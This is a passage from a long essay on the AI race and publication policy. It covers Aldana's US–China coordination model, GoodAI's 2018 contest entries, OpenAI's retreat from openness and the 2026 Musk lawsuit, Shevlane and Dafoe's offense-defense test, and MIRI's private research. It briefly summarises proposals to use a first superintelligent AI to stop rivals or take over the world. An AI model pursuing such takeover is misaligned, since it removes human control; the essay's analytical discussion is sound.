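*A Theory of International AI Coordination* (Aldana, 2018) is about the United States and China. In its model, each country can cooperate in a joint regime that sets and enforces safety standards, or defect and develop AI on its own. A country's expected gain from the regime, *c*, is the chance of a beneficial AI times the country's share of the benefit, minus the chance of a harmful AI times the harm. Its expected gain from a separate project, *v*, is calculated the same way, except that the country keeps the whole benefit. If the other country runs a separate project, both countries face the extra risk from it.

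In this model, a country that defects while the other cooperates still collects its share from the regime, so it gains by defecting whenever *v* is above 0. If both defect, the regime collapses, and defecting is better only if *v* is greater than *c*. In one of Aldana's examples, a beneficial AI is worth 10 and a harmful one is worth −9. Each country thinks its own project is equally likely to produce either, so *v* is 5 − 4.5, or 0.5. The regime has a 90% chance of success and divides the benefit equally, so *c* is 4.5 − 0.9, or 3.6. Each country is tempted to defect while the other cooperates, although both do worst if both defect.

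Now suppose both governments come to believe that a harmful AI would cause a loss of 11. Then *v* drops to −0.5 while *c* is still 3.4, and neither has any reason to defect. This is why Aldana advises shifting public or elite opinion towards recognising catastrophic risks. Similarly, in a later game model by RAND, an American research organisation, incentives favour acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks.

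Advice like this is useless if it stays private, and it doesn't explain how to build AI. Publishing it could still backfire by making AI look more powerful and therefore more desirable. If the campaign that raised the perceived harm from 9 to 11 also raised the perceived benefit from 10 to 13, *v* would be 1 and the temptation to defect would be stronger than before.

*Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, distinguishes local solutions, which make one AI system safe, from global ones, which ensure that no AI on Earth is dangerous. It sorts the global solutions into four groups: no advanced AI, because of a ban or something more violent; one AI that stops anybody from building another; many AIs that police each other; and humans becoming part of the AI themselves. Turchin and Denkenberger thought a global ban would be unworkable without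 a powerful world government. They also argued against using the first superintelligent AI to take over the world, because even the intention could provoke a nuclear attack.

Turchin and Denkenberger's winning entry contains nothing that would help an engineer build AI faster. The dangerous material, if any, is in the pages on stopping AI by force. After naming a few methods in general terms, they write that other ideas are "better not discussed publicly", because those ideas might help violent opponents of technology. They were more worried about saboteurs than about people racing to build AI, but they still chose to withhold some of what they knew about the subject from a contest based on transparency.

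They were also cautious about openness elsewhere. They cited Bostrom's paper on openness as a reason to think that openness about capabilities may be dangerous, and said that a race with many participants is so complex that the effects of a well-meant intervention are hard to predict. They proposed a more commercial version of the Prague helpline, in which safety researchers would sell their safety techniques as a toolkit or a service. They expected this to reach more developers than a published document would, because a company that can instil its chosen goals in an AI saves money and trouble. They acknowledged that the buyer could also use the tools to give an AI selfish goals. The toolkit would therefore be dual-use, but suggesting that someone sell one reveals very little.

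In *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation*, the October 2018 version of his entry, Worley set out a plan for the industry to police itself. In his example, two companies each spend $1 trillion developing artificial general intelligence for a market worth $4 trillion. If one wins, it takes the whole market and makes $3 trillion, while the other loses its $1 trillion. If they tie, each makes $1 trillion. Whatever its rival does, a company makes $2 trillion more by secretly racing than by cooperating, so only penalties above that amount would deter it. Worley proposed a voluntary body that could inspect companies, impose contractual fines, organise public disapproval, share discoveries among its members and require the shutdown of any system that a company had built without cooperating. He accepted that governments might have to enforce some of this.

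Reading the plan probably wouldn't have helped anyone in the race, but carrying it out could, because shared discoveries would speed up the members that were behind and bring them closer to the leader. Bostrom's worry about evenly matched competitors would then apply, unless the inspections and penalties were strong enough to hold everyone back.

The theme of the contest may have carried more risk than any single entry. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the dangers of talking about AI as a race, including conflict and corner-cutting, and looked for descriptions that would encourage cooperation instead. Both had attended the Tokyo workshop, and their paper is dated a month later. GoodAI then invited people worldwide to think about "the AI Race", but it probably played only a tiny part in spreading the phrase. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley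 sold Washington an AI race* describes the biggest technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

### Who took part and what came of it

The contest supported the case for inclusion fairly well. Athimoolam was a freelancer, Klimek a business consultant and Stuttard a screenwriter who entered with a student of science-fiction writing. Few private workshops would have invited them. But the judges concluded that none of the 59 submissions was a complete and robust solution, and GoodAI said it had wanted a diverse pool of ideas at this stage.

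Few of the people who could have acted on the ideas took part. No one from Google, OpenAI, Facebook, Microsoft or Baidu was among the workshop participants, judges or winners. Under a plan from the Prague workshop, industry leaders were to review the ten best entries and award a separate "business acceptance" prize, which would at least have made them read the proposals. GoodAI's accounts of the 2018 contest mention only one jury.

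Five of the prize winners discussed their ideas in a session on the AI race at a conference on human-level AI in Prague that August. The session also included people from the chip-maker NVIDIA, the US military research agency DARPA and a United Nations institute. According to GoodAI's *HLAI Conference*, more than 500 people attended the conference, including representatives of Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Facebook AI Research, but none of those three companies appears on GoodAI's list of guests for the session on the race. There is no sign that any frontier developer or government later used an entry. An official may have picked up an idea without saying so, but six papers with small prizes and few readers would not be the most likely source.

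The absence of any known harm is weak evidence that publishing solutions to the race is safe, because published work can neither help racers nor restrain them if they don't read it. At one count, Worley's paper had 575 downloads and no comments on its preprint server.

Worley posted a summary as *Avoiding AI Races Through Self-Regulation* on a public forum in March 2018, and it drew some useful criticism. A reader asked what would happen if nine out of ten organisations joined and the last one carried on without oversight, and added that the rules might slow members down and so give organisations a reason to stay out. Worley replied that members could share trade secrets on a secure forum, and that the body could also act as a cartel and keep outsiders from the market. The reply shows how quickly a plan for restraint can come to depend on spreading capabilities, even if only among members.

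Aldana's paper would have benefited from a similar exchange. He presents one of his numerical examples as a Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperation is best only for a player who expects the other to cooperate too. With his numbers, each country does better by cooperating even if the other defects. One gets −4.91 by cooperating instead of −10.1 by defecting, and the other gets −7.49 instead of −10.4. Neither country needs assurance that the other will cooperate, so the example is the wrong one for studying trust. The version published in the Yale Review of International Studies still contains the error.

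The contest's clearest result was a special issue of a journal, to which Yampolskiy invited the entrants to submit papers. *Artificial Superintelligence* (Yampolskiy and Duettmann, 2020) reprinted the issue's ten articles. One of them, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019), is a revision of the catalogue from a winning entry, written with a third author and examined by three anonymous reviewers. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who had been at the Tokyo workshop, wrote another.

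The contest made less difference than this list suggests. Aldana thanked his adviser, Allan Dafoe, for introducing him to the subject in a seminar, and might well have written his paper without GoodAI. Turchin had already been writing about such risks for years. GoodAI said the next round would probably set measurable targets and test solutions for robustness, but it seems not to have held a second round on the race. A later contest in the series, the Animal-AI Olympics, tested AI agents on skills such as spatial and causal reasoning.

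### A host with a stake in the answer

Rosa and colleagues argued that people trust those who are open about their values and goals and consistent in what they do. GoodAI said openly that it was building general AI, and it did not hide its dislike of heavy regulation. The Prague report expressed the hope that transparency would reduce "regulation over-shooting and unreasonable political control", and the Tokyo report warned that fearmongering could lead to overregulation. Readers could therefore take GoodAI's interests into account when they judged the contest.

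But a company that may gain from light regulation also chose the criteria, drew up the shortlist and supplied one of the judges. Two of the five criteria favoured proposals that suited developers. A strict licensing law would lose points on acceptance if companies opposed it, and on integrity if it put some of them at a disadvantage. Worley's plan fitted these criteria well. One of his models was TrustArc, a privacy certifier whose success, in his view, had kept governments outside the European Union from regulating online privacy much.

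There is little evidence that GoodAI's interests decided the result. Turchin and Denkenberger discussed bans and a UN agency with inspection powers, and won one of the larger prizes. Four of the five judges came from outside the company, and the judges had good reason in 2018 to doubt that governments would agree to anything strict. But even when every document is public, an outsider cannot tell a fair preference for voluntary measures from a self-interested one, which is a problem for the argument from trust.

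In a race, trust matters most between developers that could each win. The contest did not require GoodAI to reveal its progress, slow its research or accept an inspection, so it gave rivals no new reason to expect GoodAI to hold back. Rosa now works mainly on computer games, AI characters and autonomous drones. GoodAI never became a frontier developer and never had to decide whether to follow any of the proposals it had rewarded.

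## OpenAI and openness as a remedy for the race

Unlike GoodAI, OpenAI became a frontier developer and repeatedly had to decide how much of its work to share. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, launched it in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. They feared that Google would control advanced AI, and they wanted to prevent this by giving the technology to everyone. By 2023 OpenAI was disclosing almost nothing about how it built its best models. The founders had privately expected almost from the start to become less open.

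### The founders' reasoning

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would pay its staff like a start-up but hold the technology for the world through a non-profit. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

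Google bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, in 2014. Musk testified in 2026 that Google had held all the money, computing power and talent in the field at the time, and that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to it, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). In a February 2016 email, he wrote that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

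In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and to share any patents with the world. Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), saying that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. When Levy asked whether that would empower a Dr. Evil, Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI far stronger than all the others, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

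This argument assumes that defence can keep up with attack. A thousand well-meaning users of powerful AI can contain a malicious user only if they can block an attack before it does damage. The argument is also about who uses AI, so it has little bearing on a developer that loses control of its own system because it rushed.

Openness also helped with recruitment. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent". OpenAI could not match its rivals' pay, so it had to rely partly on the freedom to publish and a public-spirited mission. It raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch, but Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered one member of the team about $1.25 million a year.

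The founders had put limits on the promise before they made it, though Altman's answers to Levy gave no hint of them. In June 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that they would keep discussing which work to open-source. In November he planned bylaws requiring board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) and *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) both reproduced a launch text saying that AI should be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

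### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

In the *Slate Star Codex* essay, published six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the plan. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race because he skips the testing. The hope had been that the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes his designs, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world determines how fast the race goes.

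Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness makes the same point about evenly matched competitors. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander was more explicit about when it applies. He worried about a "hard takeoff", in which AI quickly goes from feeble to far beyond human ability, and about AI that is difficult to control. If both worries are mistaken, there will be many AIs of similar strength, and OpenAI is right to be concerned about who owns them. If both are justified, spreading the designs could be fatal. Alexander judged the benefit in the first case far too small to justify the risk in the second.

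Events since 2015 have looked more like a mixture. Progress has taken years, several companies are close together, and the control problem is still unsolved. Both sides are therefore partly right, since sharing prevents a monopoly but also keeps the competitors level.

One reply, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, disputed the hard takeoff. It argued that an AI has to interact with the world to gain knowledge, which limits how fast it can improve. It also argued that an early human-level system would use so many resources that its owners could hardly hide it, so governments under public pressure could find secret projects and stop them. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a hidden Dr. Evil, but a weaker answer to the fear of Dr. Amoral, who may run a well-known company and break no law.

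Another critic objected to OpenAI's existence in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. The critic argued that DeepMind was more dangerous with a credible close competitor than without one, and that OpenAI's published results would help create more competitors, some less committed to safety. The first argument would apply even if OpenAI published nothing.

Alexander's essay reached the founders within weeks. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Musk the link and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, who replied 48 minutes later. Sutskever agreed that, if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He wrote that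 it would "make sense to start being less open" once AI was nearer. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

Sutskever thus accepted the objection for the late stages of the race and set it aside for the early ones. But early openness affects who is still in the race later. A laboratory that publishes to attract staff and attention also teaches its future rivals, and it cannot take back what they have learned once it stops publishing.

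Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, put a milder version to the public in March 2016, in answers he drafted for a fact checker at Wired. He wrote that giving away research was the best approach for the time being, but that later it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. It is hard to tell how much Alexander's criticism influenced this, because Altman had already allowed for exceptions the previous summer.

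### The charter of 2018

OpenAI made the change of direction official in a charter it published in April 2018. OpenAI said that it still published most of its research, but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This resembles Bostrom's division, with capabilities research increasingly closed and safety research open.

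The charter also contained a new remedy for the race. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AI development might become a competition without time for adequate precautions, so it said it would stop competing and start helping if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be that the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

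Such a promise could do more to ease a race than publishing papers could, if rivals believed it. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to success. Nobody else can hold OpenAI to the promise, so it gives little assurance to a company considering whether to slow down.

### What OpenAI withheld with GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It published a paper about the model and released the smallest of four versions, but withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. Anyone who has the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can run the model without paying to train it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) recounts that OpenAI feared people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments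 and news. OpenAI called the policy an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security, where researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public.

OpenAI released the second version in May and the third in August. It released the full model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November, after a delay of almost nine months.

Critics argued that the delay was unnecessary or would not work. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his team published one in full, he accepted that they carried dangers but argued that this called for more openness, because researchers need access to build defences. Two master's students at Brown University recreated GPT-2 and published their version in August to show that a malicious group could do the same. A team at the University of Washington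 built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and shared it so that others could learn to detect such text.

OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also found that people considered the model's text convincing. Its own detector caught about 95% of that text, but OpenAI thought it too unreliable to use alone. The lack of evidence of misuse could mean that the danger had been exaggerated, or that criminals had no need for such a tool in 2019. Months of delay may have given platforms time to prepare, but this can't be measured without a comparison case.

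The reasons OpenAI gave concerned propagandists. The paper had already given competing laboratories the important part by describing how the model worked and showing that a larger model trained on more text could do tasks it hadn't been specifically trained to do. A company with money and engineers could start on its own version the day the paper came out.

### Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

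Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that both sides of the GPT-2 dispute had borrowed their arguments from computer security, and asked whether those arguments hold for AI. Their test compares how much a publication helps people who would do harm with how much it helps people who would prevent it.

The harm from publishing research depends first on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. It also depends on whether they can use the research, which requires them to notice it, understand it and have whatever else it requires. They may also be able to use defensive knowledge to attack, for instance by studying a published detector to learn how to evade it.

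The same two considerations apply to defenders, along with three others: how many more people will work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. Disclosing a software flaw tends to help defenders, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and millions of computers install it automatically. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe thought much AI misuse was closer to the centrifuge case, because it exploits social habits. For example, criminals had used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

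Publishing a result most helps people who can use it but could not have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and where it falls depends on what someone publishes.

| What a developer releases | Who gains most | What OpenAI did with GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific insight | Capable groups that had not quite found it themselves | Published in February 2019 |
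| Code | Less capable groups that could not rebuild it from a paper | Withheld the training code in February 2019 |
| Trained weights | Groups that cannot afford the training | Released the full set in November 2019 |

OpenAI therefore delayed what a small propaganda outfit would have needed and published immediately what a rival laboratory would have wanted.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about deliberate misuse, but in an appendix they suggest that the test also applies to people who use a technology negligently or put other goals ahead of its risks, which fairly describes a racing developer. Suppose a laboratory publishes a better training method. An equally good rival that would have found the method in two months gains two months. A second-tier company with plenty of computing power that would have needed two years gains nearly all of that time. A student without hardware gains little.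 Publication therefore helps companies just behind the frontier most, and so increases the number of serious competitors. OpenAI was once such a company. It built GPT-2 and its successors on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

Publication helps defence less in a race than in computer security. When the danger comes from a defect in the technology, the main solution is to fix the defect, before or after publication. Software users want the patch because it protects them, but a racing developer has a reason to refuse any fix that slows it down. It is therefore good to publish a safety method that takes no extra time or money to adopt, but not a more powerful method with an expensive safeguard, unless a law or an agreement makes everyone use the safeguard.

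Developers often defend publishing a result by saying that somebody else would soon have published it. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set this argument aside when deciding whether to publish, and to ask instead which policy they would like the whole field to follow. If five laboratories each expect the others to publish within three months, each can truthfully say that its own paper makes only three months' difference, but together they publish everything. The three months is still the right measure for judging afterwards what effect one paper had.

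The test covers only security. It leaves out other benefits of openness that Shevlane and Dafoe list, including the chance for outsiders to see what goes on inside laboratories and hold them to account. Outsiders had less chance to do this at OpenAI with each new model.

### Later models and the lawsuit

In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long paper that gave the model's size and training method, but it let customers use the model only through a paid service. In March 2023 it published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, hardware, computing budget, data and training method. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications. Sutskever told The Verge that week that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much. He said safety was not yet as important a reason for secrecy as competition, although in 2016 he had justified future secrecy by the danger of an unsafe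 AI in unscrupulous hands.

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, first sued the company in early 2024 for abandoning its founding mission. The proceedings revealed how OpenAI's leaders had thought about openness once they were ahead. In an email to the board on 1 October 2022, Altman said he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, before the start-up Stability AI or someone else did. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

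*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) published messages from the same year. In them, Sutskever worried that OpenAI was not going far enough with open source "to really hurt" Stability. Mira Murati, another senior executive, wanted to reach more developers in order to keep OpenAI's lead and reduce competition, but she objected to rushing out a release merely because Stability was planning one.

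Alexander had feared nearly the opposite, that open science would bring rivals closer. Altman expected an open product to keep rivals out, since few investors will back a company whose product a competitor gives away. Both can be right, because the leading laboratories can learn almost nothing from a two-year-old model, but its release can ruin a newcomer's business. If extra competitors make a race more dangerous, as they usually do in the Armstrong model, the plan might have reduced the risk. Nothing in the email suggests that Altman had that in mind, and OpenAI did not carry out the plan at the time. After GPT-2, it released no language model with open weights until August 2025.

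The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told jurors to ask themselves whether OpenAI had a charitable mission to develop safe, open-source AI for humanity, as The Ringer (2026) reported. OpenAI's lawyers relied on the "Yup" email. They also asked Musk whether his company xAI had open-sourced its advanced models. He answered "No, but it will", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

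In closing arguments, OpenAI's side said it had removed open source from its legal statement of purpose because openness would have accelerated its competitors' progress. KTVU's *Live updates* dates the change to 2022, though OpenAI's amended articles are from April 2020. The explanation uses Alexander's objection as a legal defence. A careful leader that wanted time for safety work could equally give the same explanation as a business protecting its market. The messages about Stability make the second reading more plausible, at least for 2022.

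On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, as SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reported. The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had owed anyone openness. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal. The judge had told the lawyers early on that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI, so it did not test whether secrecy had made anything safer.

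### Did public warnings recruit the racers?

Some critics hold the people who warned about AI partly responsible for the race. These critics argue that telling the world AI might become the most powerful technology ever inspired ambitious people to try to build it first.

There is strong evidence that concern about the dangers of AI helped motivate OpenAI's founders. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Three months later he proposed the Manhattan Project to Musk, who had publicly called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". When they later discussed turning OpenAI into a company, Sutskever suggested that its mission might be to minimise existential risk "by building friendly AGI", and Musk agreed, according to notes that OpenAI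 published. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most alarmed writers on AI risk, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI and had helped DeepMind to get funding. Altman had some interest in giving his fiercest critic this credit, but his 2015 emails, which he did not write for the public, also show concern about the dangers of AI.

People who left OpenAI then founded competing developers. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified about the February 2018 meeting at which Musk told the staff he was leaving. Achiam said Musk wanted to build artificial general intelligence very fast because he was afraid of what someone else would do with it. Achiam told him in front of everyone that this sounded reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Musk founded xAI in 2023. By then seven former leaders of OpenAI had set up Anthropic, which also presents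 itself as a more careful developer.

The usual reply is that these companies, or others like them, would have arisen anyway, and a good deal of evidence supports it. Google already owned DeepMind when Altman wrote to Musk, and it later developed the transformer. The salaries that Facebook and Google were offering in 2015 show how much large companies already wanted AI researchers. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that Microsoft took an interest in OpenAI because it seemed to be falling behind Google, so without OpenAI it would probably have looked for another way to catch up.

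Even if a race would have happened without OpenAI, it might have been slower or had fewer competitors. Google had announced a conversational model in 2021 but had not released it widely when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Google then hurried to release its own product. Without OpenAI, the commercial race might have started a year or more later, though this is a guess. The founders' fears about AI therefore probably affected the timing of the race and the number of competitors much more than whether it happened.

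"It's going to happen anyway" is also a poor reason to join a race, for the same reason that "someone else will publish it" is a poor reason to publish. Altman, Musk and the founders of Anthropic could each believe that one more careful competitor would do little harm, but together they added three companies to the frontier.

Even if the charge is right about OpenAI, silence would not necessarily have been safer. The founders had absorbed two warnings: that nobody might be able to control a very powerful AI, which is a reason not to build it, and that whoever controlled it might rule everyone else, which is a reason to build it before Google does. People are much more likely to join the race because of the second warning, and the founders didn't need a book to learn it. Musk had been an early investor in DeepMind and knew its founders, so he would have heard about their ambitions even if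 Bostrom and Yudkowsky had published nothing.

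## MIRI: research kept private, then public campaigning

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Altman credited him with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. For years MIRI, a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, published most of its findings. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described it as the first prominent group to do so. Two years later MIRI largely gave up on the research it had kept private, and since 2023 it has campaigned publicly for a worldwide halt to the development of AI more capable than humans.

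### What MIRI was afraid of revealing

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce errors. Nobody designs the reasoning that results, so even the people who trained the network struggle to understand it. In 2017 MIRI began looking for a different foundation for AI that would make systems transparent from the start and easier to align with their developers' intentions. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, described the programme in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* but withheld the technical details.

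Soares called the aim "deconfusion", by which he meant being able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity in ways that a student can now avoid, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts. He thought people were similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal.

Soares used two analogies to explain why he was wary of publishing. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the rounding error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the methods that can. MIRI would want every developer to adopt an insight like interval arithmetic, but publishing one like probability theory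 might help them build dangerous systems sooner. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind a new insight would be, since the ideas that follow from it may take five or ten years to appear. He therefore favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

Soares also said the danger would be small if deep learning was already close to producing human-level AI, because MIRI's theories would then come too late to influence how anyone built it. MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it was close.

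Other alignment researchers have since argued that this kind of caution comes from overrating ideas. They say engineers at AI companies already have more ideas than they can test, and ignore most that reach them without experimental results. On this view, a tested trick that halves the cost of training would be worth hiding, but a half-formed theory of optimisation would probably go unread.

### How the rule worked

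MIRI called its research "nondisclosed-by-default". It kept results inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected release to bring a particular safety benefit. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that even before this policy MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure its work on logical induction was harmless before releasing it. That work was a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and involved no practical engineering. Under the new rule, researchers could share results with colleagues first and consider wider release later.

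The rule had exceptions. Evan Hubinger, a new researcher, wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that he and the institute had agreed to exempt his research agenda. A comment under his post added that no bureaucracy was necessary if everyone involved thought a piece of work should obviously be public. Soares also left open sharing research selectively, for example with other closed safety groups.

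MIRI researchers also kept some work secret from each other. One who left in 2017 later recalled being told not to ask colleagues what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, staff were to describe their projects to an executive, who could put people with similar interests in touch. The researcher thought this made little sense among people who already understood the danger. The secrecy also made it harder to get criticism from colleagues, which matters more when outsiders can't see the work.

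### The hoped-for gain in thinking

MIRI kept its research private partly to avoid helping those racing to build AI, but also because it expected secrecy to help its researchers think better. Soares reported that he and many of them flinched away from ideas whose effects on capabilities they had not yet considered. Because safety and capabilities are so closely related, this ruled out a large area that might contain the deepest insights. He did not want researchers to have "walls within their own heads". Participants in MIRI retreats where everyone knew the ideas would stay private said they thought more freely and had wider-ranging discussions.

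Soares expected a smaller gain in concentration, because researchers would no longer have to defend early intuitions to a wide audience or translate them into familiar terms. He compared MIRI's current work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which contained hundreds of pages of discoveries about electromagnetism. Most scientists could safely skip the notebooks until James Clerk Maxwell condensed the discoveries into a few equations.

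The evidence for these gains was the researchers' own impressions, and the retreats differed from ordinary work in other ways besides secrecy. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) noted that small research retreats in general produce unusually good conversations, and attributed much of this to their novelty and limited length. So a retreat whose results everyone was free to publish might have done nearly as well.

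### The price of secrecy

Soares expected substantial drawbacks. Recruitment would be harder, because fewer outsiders would have a chance to collaborate with MIRI and find out whether they worked well together. Other researchers would progress more slowly without MIRI's insights, and MIRI would get less feedback from them. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support. Keeping secrets would also take effort and strain relationships. He thought MIRI could accept these drawbacks because it was now better funded and many other people were already doing outreach.

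Commenters on Rob Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018) raised further problems. One pointed out that the people who would eventually make the breakthroughs might still be students, who decide whether to enter a field by reading its existing work. Another was planning a dissertation on related questions and feared spending it on things MIRI already knew. A third argued for several independent teams, because they would be unlikely to all miss the same fatal flaw. A commenter who worked on biosecurity was more supportive, and recognised the strain of keeping what they thought about separate from what they could discuss.

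In the same discussion, two readers who had seen only an outline of the programme questioned its foundations, which gives an idea of the criticism MIRI was forgoing. One observed that MIRI used "optimisation" both for finding the maximum of a mathematical function and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences, and argued that the two have little in common. The other doubted that any replacement for neural networks could be simple, because anything that recognises cats in pictures is bound to be complicated.

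Donors reacted differently to MIRI's secrecy. One long-standing supporter, who reviewed AI safety organisations every year, stopped giving in 2019 because of it. The donor wrote that a group might publish nothing because its discoveries were dangerous, but also because it had failed to produce anything or enjoyed believing that it had exciting secrets. Large funders kept giving. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant of $7,703,750 to MIRI, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Some funders could still rely on MIRI's earlier public work, a record that a new organisation would lack if it started in secret.

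Recruitment did not collapse either. At the end of 2019, MIRI reported adding eight research staff in two years, close to its goal of about ten, although roughly half of that period came before the announcement.

MIRI's silence added to a wider problem for independent researchers. Companies now develop most of the important components of the leading language models, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and they too withhold much of what they know. An outside researcher may spend a year studying how an old model works without knowing whether the findings apply to new ones.

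### The programme fails

In December 2019 MIRI still thought it was making steady progress, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He was not sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Progress had been too slow for a field working to a deadline. MIRI reported that some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others moved on to different experiments. The institute expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year.

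MIRI was still publishing other work, which researchers elsewhere could read and extend. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant presented Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered.

MIRI's failure is weak evidence against secrecy. Its small staff was trying to replace the method behind nearly all modern AI, and might well have failed in public too. Alignment researchers who published everything in those years didn't solve the problem either. Openness might also have brought little useful criticism, since few people had engaged with MIRI's earlier papers and Soares often found that readers had misunderstood them. Outside critics might have found any flaw in the theory sooner, but if the problem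 was too hard, they could at most have persuaded MIRI to stop earlier.

Soares had predicted that keeping research private would speed it up significantly. Two years later the work was still too slow, so any gain was too small to save the programme, though nobody knows how fast the research would have gone had it been public.

Secrecy also made the failure less useful to everyone else. Researchers can normally learn from a negative result which approach to avoid or which assumption was wrong. MIRI announced that the project had failed without explaining what it had tried, so a student with a similar idea in 2021 could learn little from the failure.

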